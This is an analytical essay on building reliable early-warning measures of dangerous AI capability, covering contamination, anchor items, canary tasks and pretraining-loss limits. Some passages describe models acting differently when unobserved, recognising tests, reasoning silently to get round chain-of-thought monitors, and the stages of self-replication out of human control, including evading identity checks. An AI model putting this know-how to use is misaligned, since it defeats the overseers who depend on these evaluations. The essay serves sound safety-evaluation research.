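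Liang and colleagues generated the computer science set 32 times from the same papers, and one Llama 3 model's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 1 point. But a new round uses different papers, and this experiment doesn't show how much that changes the difficulty.

To look for contamination, they compare a model's score on a public benchmark, p, with its score on a private set in the same subject, c. Each pair has the value

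2(p − c)/(p + c)

and a model's "rugged score" is the average over all pairs, plus a similar term for benchmarks without a partner. A model with 60% on the public test and 30% on the private one gets 0.67 for that pair. The rugged scores of 14 models ranged from 0.48 to 1.41, with the Qwen and Phi families highest. Liang and colleagues read these numbers as the degree to which public benchmarks overestimate each model.

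That reading is too strong, because a model that has never seen a leaked item also gets a positive score if the private questions are harder. Some of the private scores are also implausibly low. Sequencing questions offer four orders, so guessing should give about 25%, yet Phi-3-Mini scored about 6% in computer science. Qwen3-14B scored about 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31%. The evaluators cut answers off after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and accepted only exact matches, so some models probably failed to answer in the required form. Such failures raise the rugged score even without contamination.

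The questions reuse sentences from the papers, so a model trained on those papers may have already seen the answers. Liang and colleagues used a round labelled 2024b to test models released in 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet. If the label refers to papers from late 2024, some of those models could have been trained on them. Evaluators therefore have to compare the papers' publication dates with each model's training cutoff.

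### Tests made to order

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAME, a system that writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks. One AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarises a chapter and maps which ideas depend on which. It then writes a solution with several steps before writing a question to fit it. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks the steps, the correct option and the wrong ones. Checking a solution is easier than solving the question from scratch, so the answer key should be more reliable. The system sends faulty questions back for repair up to three times and removes near-duplicates.

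FLAME produced 2,080 candidate questions from 84 chapters on machine learning and finance, and 1,854 reached the final tests. The AI usage cost $515 and the work took about eight days. Two experts then spent 118 hours checking samples and found wrong answers to 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine learning questions and to none of 102 finance questions. The questions were also hard enough to be useful, since the best model got 28% of those on machine learning wrong and 50% of those on personal finance.

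Islam and colleagues tested for contamination by hiding one of a question's wrong options and having the model guess its exact content. A wrong option rarely follows from the question, so a correct guess suggests that the model has seen the item before. In earlier work they cite, GPT-4 guessed the hidden option for 57% of the items it tried from MMLU, a widely used public test. Three leading models succeeded far less often on FLAME's questions than on three existing benchmarks, as one would expect with any newly written test. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised FLAME's questions, but they could still have memorised the textbooks or practised on similar questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote and checked the questions, were also among the models tested, so the questions may favour them.

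An evaluator could rerun the system to generate a new version of the test before each use. Islam and colleagues generated each test only once, so nobody knows how closely two versions would match in difficulty.

### Putting different tests on one scale

A warning depends on a trend, and new questions can distort it. If one model scores 50% in spring and its successor scores 60% on new questions in autumn, either the models have improved or the questions have become easier. After two updates to LiveBench, the models tested on every version scored about 1.2% lower on average, although the models had not changed. Their ranking hardly moved, with a correlation above 0.997 at each update. But the updates added only 90 questions and replaced 132, in a test that reached 1,000, so replacing every question could shift the results much more. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind record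 scores, counted seven categories in LiveBench instead of the original six, so the overall average now covers a different mix of skills.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. One version of their rugged score can compare new models within a round, and another can compare the same models across rounds, but neither can compare new models across rounds, which a warning indicator has to do.

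Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way to do this. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that the discrimination term can also reduce the weight of mislabelled items, which do a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones. Capability indexes use the same mathematics to combine many benchmarks.

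The formula depends on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of its predictions. Two rounds that share no items or models therefore have no common zero. Anchor items, which appear in both rounds, can provide one.

Suppose a is 1 for every item and all the spring items have a difficulty of 0. Model A gets half of them right, so its ability is 0. In autumn the evaluators write new items but keep some of the old ones as anchors. Model B gets half of the new items right and 73% of the anchors. Since σ(1) is 0.73, B's ability is 1. B got half the new items right, so their difficulty is also 1.

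| Case | Score on spring items | Score on autumn items | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A in spring | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Model B in autumn | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| Model B if the anchors have leaked | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Stored model A, tested again in autumn | 50% | 27% | 0 |

Each model scored 50% on the items new in its round, so comparing only those scores would show no progress. The anchor items show progress, but only roughly. With 50 of them, the 95% margin of error on B's ability is about ±0.6.

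### When the anchors leak

Anchor items are reused from one round to the next, so they remain exposed to the leaks that rotation is meant to prevent. A leaked anchor can do more damage than a leaked ordinary question because it can also distort the estimated difficulty of new items. Suppose B had trained on leaked anchors and got 88% of them right. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the evaluators would estimate its ability at 2 instead of 1. They would also estimate the difficulty of the new items at 2, and then overstate the ability of every later model they scored on those items.

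Evaluators could use each anchor in two consecutive rounds and then retire it. This limits its exposure, but scores from distant rounds can then be compared only through a chain of links, each with its own error. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.3, the combined standard error is 0.6 after four links and 0.9 after nine.

Evaluators can also check whether any anchors, the questions repeated across rounds, have become suspiciously easy. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a similar check on translated tests. It aligns two language versions using the quarter of items whose relative difficulty varies least, then looks for items that are still easier or harder than the alignment predicts. The same check could compare two rounds of a rotating test and find a few leaked anchors among many sound ones. It would not work if all the anchors leaked at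 once, because no sound ones would be left for comparison.

A better solution is to use old models as the link, so that no question has to appear twice. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) puts separate groups of items on one scale through the models that answered all of them. This is seldom practical with people, who can rarely answer every item and may learn from the ones they do, but a stored model doesn't change between tests. In the example, the evaluators could run model A on the autumn items and find that it gets 27% right. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, the difficulty of those items is 1, and B's score of 50% again gives an ability of 1. White and colleagues already have the data for such a link, because they run their 40 to 50 models on each set of new questions.

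The old models have to remain available, so models with public weights are a better choice than commercial ones, which companies withdraw. The link also weakens as AI improves. If the difficulty of new items is 4 units above an old model's ability, the model gets fewer than 2% of them right, and each answer provides about a fourteenth as much information about difficulty as an answer to a well-matched item. Evaluators therefore have to keep adding newer models to the panel.

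Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used a panel of nine open models to set difficulties on four scales, then placed five other models on them. When a model fell within the panel's range, a shortened test differed from the full set of anchors by 0.13 to 0.24 units on average. For models outside the range, the average gap was about 0.7 on two of the four scales. Wang and colleagues extend a scale by creating items near the new model's level and running the panel on them. A warning indicator will often need such extensions because the models that matter most are usually stronger than any in the panel.

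### The cost of replacing dangerous questions

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that rotating tests take a lot of work, make progress hard to track and soon go stale as developers absorb the published questions. Testing the same stored models in each round solves much of the comparison problem, and staleness matters less if evaluators never planned to reuse the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues concede that their own alternative, unlearnable questions, suits agentic tests poorly, because an agent's actions change what it sees next. Many tests of hacking and of escape from human control are agentic, so evaluators running them would still need some other protection.

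The amount of work is a stronger objection. FLAME's experts needed about 24 minutes to check a question. At that rate, checking a 500-question test takes 200 hours, and two rounds a year take 400, not counting the time to write the questions. The FLAME questions came from standard textbooks, and the experts were a PhD graduate and a PhD student. Far fewer people can judge a question about modifying a pathogen, and evaluators may have to vet them and keep their work away from ordinary AI services. Tests with long tasks take even more time. For a time-horizon test, timing one expert on each of 50 new 16-hour tasks would take 800 hours.

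Replacing only part of a test each round reduces the burden. If evaluators replaced a sixth of a 500-question test each round, as LiveBench does, checking would take about 33 hours. Programs can also create some kinds of items. LiveBench's logic puzzles come from a generator with a solver that confirms each has exactly one answer. A hacking test could similarly vary the layout of a network and the flaw hidden in it. White and colleagues warn that changing only the numbers in old problems leaves them very similar to the training data and no harder than before. Evaluators could instead replace items only when a check suggests a leak. That would save the most expert time, but they would rely on a compromised test until they noticed.

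### New questions of a familiar kind

A developer can train a model on the same type of task even if the test questions are always new. ArxivRoll's code is public, so a developer could run it on old papers to generate a huge supply of practice questions for reinforcement learning. Programming contests have years of archived problems that could be used the same way. A model trained this way would do better in every future round, but the skill might not carry over to anything else. Item response theory would not reveal the problem, because stored models would still give the right difficulties for the new items and the trained model would correctly get a higher ability score for that narrow type of task.

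Such practice does not make the score misleading if the task is itself the danger, as with hacking. When evaluators use the task as a sign of some broader ability, they can change the type of task as well as the questions. Jain and colleagues compared the contest problems in their test, LiveCodeBench, with HumanEval+, an improved version of an older set of short programming exercises. A small DeepSeek model solved 59.8% of the exercises but only 26.3% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Many other open models with extra training also did much worse on the contest problems, while commercial models and models without that extra training did about equally well on both. This suggests the extra training had prepared the open models for a narrow kind of exercise, which HumanEval+ scores did not reveal.

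However, a new type of task makes the trend harder to follow, because stored models can link two tests only if both measure the same ability. If a model has improved at one type and not the other, no single number describes its progress. Evaluators could run both types for a few rounds before retiring the older one. If a new model improves only on the older type, it was probably trained on that type. Improvement on both is much better evidence of a broader ability, because developers have had no time to train on the newer type.

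## The case for canary tasks that no developer has reason to train on

Evaluators keep test questions secret or rotate them because they assume developers would otherwise train on them. It may be simpler to test something developers don't care about. Evaluators choose canary tasks that a model should be able to complete some time before it becomes dangerous, just as canaries in coal mines collapsed before the air could kill the miners. If success at the task also has no commercial value, the score should rise only when models become more capable in general.

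Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, popularised the idea in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's point-by-point reply, *Response to Oren Etzioni*, reprints the whole article.

### Etzioni's four canaries

Etzioni wanted signs of approaching superintelligence that people could check. The first was the automatic formulation of learning problems. A person learning to drive, for example, signs up for lessons, notices that parking is going badly, works out what was wrong with the angle and asks the instructor. Etzioni argued that in machine learning, people formulated the problems and left only the final calculation to the machine.

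The second canary was a car that drives as well as a person, and the third was an AI doctor that can interview patients and consult colleagues in addition to reading scans. The fourth was a limited version of the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that a trophy didn't fit into a carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa couldn't answer. Sentences like the one about the trophy, where the reader needs common sense to tell what "it" refers to, are called Winograd schemas.

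Etzioni excluded the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. He also excluded games such as Go because engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem. Both exclusions are sensible, but the reason for the second also counts against using self-driving cars as a canary. Companies had spent years building systems only for driving, so success would reflect their effort as much as general progress in AI.

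### How experts could choose canaries

Kokotajlo complained that Etzioni's list rested on intuition. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method, which they developed further in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). The method starts from an event people want warning of and has three steps.

In the first step, experts name milestones on the way to human-level AI. Few people know what human-level AI would require, so the interviewer asks machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone.

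In the second step, the experts draw a graph of how the milestones depend on each other. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. Small groups with mixed expertise draw their own graphs, then combine what the graphs have in common and vote on disagreements that discussion can't settle. They can also give each milestone a value between 0 and 1 and each arrow a weight, so that a computer can simulate how progress on one milestone spreads to the others.

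Finally, the experts pick the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. These are the canaries, because progress on them should lead to progress in many other areas.

For a narrower danger, such as the manipulation of elections, the interviewer would ask people who run online political campaigns what technical limits they face. If they said that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, experts in language and machine learning would map the steps towards a more convincing one. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that sentiment analysis, the detection of emotion in text, might be a canary.

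Part of the method has been tried out on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. Interviews with 25 experts produced more than 30 milestones, from grammar and object permanence to conscious perception. Fourteen of the experts worked in machine learning or AI, and the rest came from philosophy, mathematics, cognitive psychology, neuroscience, neuro-informatics, animal cognition and engineering.

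Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without weights. In the 2020 map, two milestones had clearly more outgoing arrows than the rest. One was symbol-like representation, the ability to form abstract, separable concepts that a system can attach symbols to and recombine. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form the system can retrieve and revise. Flexible memory had arrows to five other milestones:

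- reinterpreting old data in the light of new information
- learning from data that keeps changing
- learning continually
- acting in environments where rewards come long after actions
- reasoning by analogy

The 2021 paper used the same interviews but added a third canary, the ability to hypothesize about things that can't be observed, such as another agent's intentions. The choice of canaries evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers interpret the graph.

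Cremer and Whittlestone call their map of milestones far from definitive and expect it to need revision as vague milestones break up into smaller ones. Machine learning researchers may overrate their own specialities, and outsiders may not know what current systems can do. A larger and more varied group should produce a better map but will find it harder to agree on one. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that the delay between a canary and what follows could be very short, and that the map doesn't include timescales. They would still rather have a few false alarms than miss something important, so they suggest a low bar for what counts as a canary.

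A more basic problem is that counting outgoing arrows tends to pick the abilities developers most want. An ability that unlocks ten others is a good warning, but for the same reason it is a good research investment, so laboratories are likely to target it. Cremer and Whittlestone recognise part of this problem. They warn that a map of milestones could improve the field's research plans and speed up the progress it is meant to monitor, though they think the benefits of preparing outweigh this risk.

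Neither paper includes a test for its canaries, though the first recommends developing some. On their map, symbol-like representation supports grammar and mathematical reasoning. Models have since become very good at both, yet nobody can say when they acquired symbol-like representations, and researchers still disagree about whether they have them. Flexible memory is just as hard to judge. An agent that keeps notes in files and searches them later is storing and reusing knowledge, though perhaps not in the way the experts meant.

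### Etzioni's list in late 2026

| Canary | State in late 2026 | Were companies working towards it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | Partly reached | Yes, to speed up AI research |
| Self-driving cars | Reached within limited areas | Yes, since well before 2020 |
| AI doctors | Reached in staged consultations, not across a doctor's whole job | Yes |
| Limited Turing tests | Reached | Yes |

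Language models had nearly matched people on Winograd schemas before Etzioni's article appeared. By the end of 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues, several of them at Etzioni's own institute, had collected about 44,000 new problems of the same kind and trained an existing model on them. In *WinoGrande*, they reported that it scored 90.1% on the schemas, against about 92% for people. A commenter on Kokotajlo's reply cited a lower record, saying that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had raised the best score from 63% to 71%. Sakaguchi and colleagues also asked whether high scores on such problems overestimated machines' common sense.

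Another commenter had noted that Winograd schemas have a rigid format and cover few kinds of problem, which makes them more open to Goodhart's law than a conversation with an expert who knows how to trip up a machine. But a model has since passed a conversational test too. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then said which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona. By Etzioni's account, human-level AI should have arrived by then, but few people drew that conclusion from a five-minute chat.

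Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates and found far fewer injury crashes. In medicine, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) describes a study in which actors played patients in text consultations with either Google's AMIE system or one of 20 primary care doctors. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Most doctors don't work by text chat, so the comparison may have favoured AMIE, and diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job.

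The first canary, AI formulating its own learning problems, went the longest without being triggered. Kokotajlo argued for more urgency than Etzioni, but agreed in 2020 that AI would probably not do this within ten years. Less than seven years later, according to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. People still set many of the problems, but machines no longer do only the final calculation.

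These events had little effect as warnings. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across the board) was imminent. AI passed each of them, but most people didn't conclude that AGI was near. Conversation came closest to being an exception. A few months after ChatGPT made fluent conversation with a machine commonplace, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what to do once machines could converse fluently, and the pause didn't happen.

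All four canaries were things that companies wanted to sell or use, so each success could be dismissed as the result of engineers working hard on that problem.

### Precursors that evaluators can test now

A better canary task should give warning before the danger arrives, and nobody should benefit from raising its score. There is some evidence that neglected measures behave differently from popular ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. It also cautions that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning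 models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in training or serving customers. It is clearly linked to danger, because a model that misbehaves only when nobody is checking must be able to tell when nobody is checking. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, built an early test of more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some questions test whether a model knows facts about itself, and others test whether it can recognise its own writing or predict its own behaviour. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

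Chat models scored higher on this test than the raw models they were built from, but no higher on general knowledge. Training a model to be a helpful assistant therefore seems to raise its situational awareness even if nobody is trying to raise the score. This makes sense because an assistant is more useful if it knows which tools it has and when its knowledge ends.

Later tests require the model to act. Phuong and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, wrote 11 challenges in which an agent has to find out about its own set-up or change it. According to Google's safety report that November, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on some easier challenges were uneven, so the number of challenges solved is not a smooth measure of situational awareness. As situational awareness rises, models also get better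 at recognising tests, which can make the other indicators unreliable.

Reasoning without writing out the steps is a more promising candidate. Many safety measures rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so a model that can work through a long plan without writing it down could get around them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, measured this ability in December 2025 by making models answer mathematics problems at once. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a strong school competitor about 3.5 minutes. This time horizon had doubled about every nine months, compared with four months on METR's original plot of ordinary time horizons. An AI model had estimated the human times, so the trend is more reliable than the 3.5-minute figure.

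Developers have less reason to improve a model's score without written reasoning, because models usually answer better when they can write their reasoning out. But written reasoning costs money and keeps customers waiting, so developers still have some reason to build models that need less of it.

### The parts of self-replication

RepliBench, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tests the abilities a model would need to spread out of human control: obtaining money and computers, copying its weights out of the developer's systems, setting itself up on new machines and continuing to run there. Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to cover these abilities. In 15 of the families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest version of each family, it reached that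 level in 9.

Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds is a sensitive measure. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7% gives even odds of at least one success in ten. The score therefore starts to rise long before a model is reliable, as it should in a precursor test.

Much of the score also comes from commercially useful skills. Companies pay for agents that can rent a server, install software and keep it running. There is much less demand for agents that can get past a bank's or cloud provider's identity checks, which was one of the tasks the models struggled with. An average across all the tasks hides this difference. Suppose replication has four stages, each with an independent chance of success, and developers train on the first three. The average could then rise even if the models got no better at the fourth.

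| Chances of success at the four stages | Average score | Chance of completing all four |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 70% | 7% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 10% | 77% | 10% |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 50% | 80% | 36% |

In the second row, ordinary product development raises the average by 7 points but hardly changes the danger. In the third row, progress on the neglected stage raises the average by 10 points and makes replication five times as likely. An evaluator should therefore report the stages separately and watch the weakest one most closely. The drawback is that once models begin to pass the weakest stage, there may be little time left to respond. A model might also bypass that stage, for instance by paying a person to pass the identity check.

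### METR's judgement tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR covers abilities that could speed up AI research. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. Two of these, designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, look like canaries because they require judgement and models still do them badly.

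Designing an evaluation is close to Etzioni's first canary, since the model has to decide what to measure and how. It also resembles "metric identification", a milestone from the Cremer and Whittlestone interviews, which is the ability to find a measure of success that a system can optimise while still doing the task as intended.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the trend is less reassuring. Newsroom America reports that the best work was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that METR now calls the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff.

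METR (2026) found a similar split in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based the first judgement mainly on one task, a speed contest in training a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to review and edit the published summary.

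Developers could profit from these abilities. An AI that designs good evaluations would be valuable to every AI company. The commercial value of scoring philosophical arguments is less obvious, but a model that does it reliably could also grade other models' work where no program can check it. Developers would very much like such a grader because it would let them use reinforcement learning on vague tasks as well as on code.

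A busy expert has to judge each attempt at these tasks, which makes them hard to train on and so protects them from targeting. It also makes them poor measures of capability, because an evaluator can get only a few attempts judged and the experts may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed. If someone finds a way to score these tasks accurately without much expert time, the trend will become clearer, but developers will also be able to train on the tasks.

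OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite. But the tasks in that suite were both easier to do and easier to check, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from targeting.

### Whether useful precursors can stay untargeted

The main objection to canary tasks is that most precursors of dangerous capabilities are useful. Planning, memory, computer skills and knowledge of one's own limits all make a model more dangerous, but customers will pay for all of them, so there could be very few precursors that no developer wants.

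A canary can still work when there is commercial demand for the ability it measures. If developers train a model to plan well in all sorts of situations, it becomes better at planning, and an alarm based on planning ought to go off. Demand spoils a canary when developers can raise the score without improving the wider ability, as happened with Winograd schemas. It is therefore better to ask whether anyone gains from the score itself, or from training a model on a narrow version of the task, than whether the ability is in demand.

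A canary task with no practical use depends on general progress, so it may lag behind a danger that developers train for directly. Suppose evaluators use an obscure puzzle as an early sign of hacking ability. If developers train heavily on finding software flaws because security firms pay for it, models could become dangerous hackers while their puzzle scores stay flat. Something like this may already have happened in AI research, where METR's judgement tasks still look difficult for models, yet AI may be doubling the pace of progress at one company. The best canary would therefore improve with the same training as the danger but have a score that nobody wants to raise.

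Publishing a canary task can give people a reason to raise scores on it. Researchers like a test that models fail, and the developer whose model passes it first gets good publicity. A developer can train for the test without seeing the questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's task topics are known, so a company that wanted a longer time horizon could collect many machine learning and cybersecurity problems and train on those.

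A published alarm level for self-replication also gives developers a reason to keep scores low, even if nobody makes money from the ability, because reaching that level could delay a release. A developer could train the model to refuse the tasks, which might be a sensible safeguard against misuse but would hide the underlying ability.

Evaluators can reduce both pressures by naming the ability but keeping the specific tasks secret. They can also hold back a few different kinds of task and use them to check for narrow training when scores on a published canary change. This takes extra work, and it fails if the developer learns about the reserve tasks.

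### The fire alarm problem

Even a perfect canary might not make anyone act, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay begins with an experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks the students held back mainly because they were afraid of looking foolish, rather than to avoid the effort of getting up.

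A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky argues that AI has no equivalent. In his view, there may be many warning signs, but experts will always be able to dispute what they mean, and no event will make it socially acceptable to worry.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts would see the danger coming. Two years before building an aeroplane that flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away. Enrico Fermi gave only a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, three years before he produced one. But Yudkowsky chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong. One MetaFilter commenter objected that AI had the opposite record, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the commenter had been alive.

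Better evidence comes from a conference panel where Yudkowsky asked leading researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. They had been confident that AGI was far off, but only two ventured an answer. One predicted that no system would score 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which held for the two years but not for much longer. If experts can't say what AI will still be unable to do in two years, they will struggle to predict which task it will master just before it becomes dangerous.

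Etzioni wrote that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. In reply, Kokotajlo pointed out that Etzioni had also presented the canaries as signs that human-level AI was close. If preparation takes eight years and a canary gives three years' notice, people who wait for it will be five years late. Kokotajlo compares this to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak has begun to spread. One commenter added that some knowledge is useful only early on, such as which approach to building AI would be easiest to make safe.

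Etzioni also argued that preparing for a very unlikely disaster merely because it would be so terrible is like Pascal's wager, which can justify almost anything. Kokotajlo answered that people wear seatbelts and insure their houses against much less likely events. That answer depends on how likely one thinks human-level AI is, and events since 2020 have favoured Kokotajlo's view.

Supporters of canary tasks can accept most of this. Inexpensive preparation, such as research and drafting laws, can start before any warning. The canary is needed only for steps that are too expensive to take early, such as halting a training run or locking down a data centre. These steps can be quick if the plans already exist, so a few months' notice might be enough.

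Advocates of canary tasks can also answer Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm for AGI. Real fire alarms work because someone installed them and because schools and offices hold drills. People could do the same for AI by agreeing in advance that a certain result will lead to a certain response, even if some people doubt the evidence at the time. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have been an alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but there was no such agreement. An agreement also has to hold under commercial pressure, because a company with a valuable model to release will find reasons to doubt the test.

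An alarm of this kind has to be public, because it works only if everyone knows what the signal means. That conflicts with the secrecy that keeps developers from optimizing for a canary. The conflict is a particular problem for Cremer and Whittlestone's proposal, since they want canaries to start a democratic debate about AI. A government institute could publish the ability being tested, the pass mark and the agreed response while keeping the tasks secret, but the public would then have to trust the institute's report that a model had passed.

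## The case for broad measures that are hard to fake

A developer that can guess what a test is about can train for it, even without seeing the questions. Training for everything at once is much harder, so some researchers want to track a single number that reflects the full range of a model's abilities. They expect developers to target the number, but argue that the only practical way to improve it is to build a more capable model.

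The main candidates are pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and capability indexes, which combine a model's results on many tests.

### Predicting unseen code

Training a language model has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches the model to reason through problems, use tools and behave like an assistant. Pretraining loss reflects only the first stage.

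Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You show the model the first three words and check what probability it gave to "chocolate". You then do this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given the text before it)

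A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so some people call the loss "log-perplexity".

Good prediction draws on many abilities. Guessing the next line of a program is easier if you know the programming language, work out what the program is for and notice what its author still has to deal with. The loss also averages many small predictions, so it can show progress long before a model solves its first hard problem.

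OpenAI has tracked its loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5 it has measured the loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases, in an account of how OpenAI built GPT-4.5, says OpenAI chose this approach because of contamination in public tests.

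### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use such figures to set shared limits. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques get their intelligence from one fairly simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge amount of data. On this view, surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction.

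*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across the three models, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

These steps are larger than they look, because programmers make some choices that nobody could predict, so no model could bring the loss to zero. If the lowest possible loss on this code were 0.5, the avoidable part would have fallen from 0.49 to 0.26 since GPT-3.5, and if it were 0.6, from 0.39 to 0.16. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so nobody can say how much progress a further drop of 0.05 would represent.

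Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects that developers may not be testing for them. A limit on loss has an important advantage over canary tasks here because it doesn't require anyone to guess the danger in advance. Under the proposal, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Further limits would follow.

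A falling loss is also a reason to trust monitoring of a model's written reasoning less. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki wrote that better pretraining was making models much smarter even without written reasoning.

The weak point of this approach is choosing where to set the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates from a handful of OpenAI models, and a limit in that range might come too late.

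### Optimizing a number and faking it

Developers target loss more heavily than any test score, because reducing it is the purpose of pretraining. This makes loss a worse measure, but by less than Goodhart's law would suggest. A model can't lower its loss on unseen code by memorising answers or exploiting a faulty marking program, so it has to get better at predicting code.

A model could still get better at code and little else. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would exaggerate the fall in OpenAI's figures. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The three measurements correlated strongly and predicted test results about equally well. This answers the objection for open models and perhaps for OpenAI's, though Mowshowitz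 notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

A limit reverses the incentive, because a developer close to it would rather report a high loss than a low one. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler developer could train a model to reserve 4% of its probability for a meaningless token, and have its customer-facing software ignore that token. Every correct token would then get 96% of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, to the loss. The developer could report a loss of 0.72 for a model whose true loss is 0.68, and the model would be no less capable.

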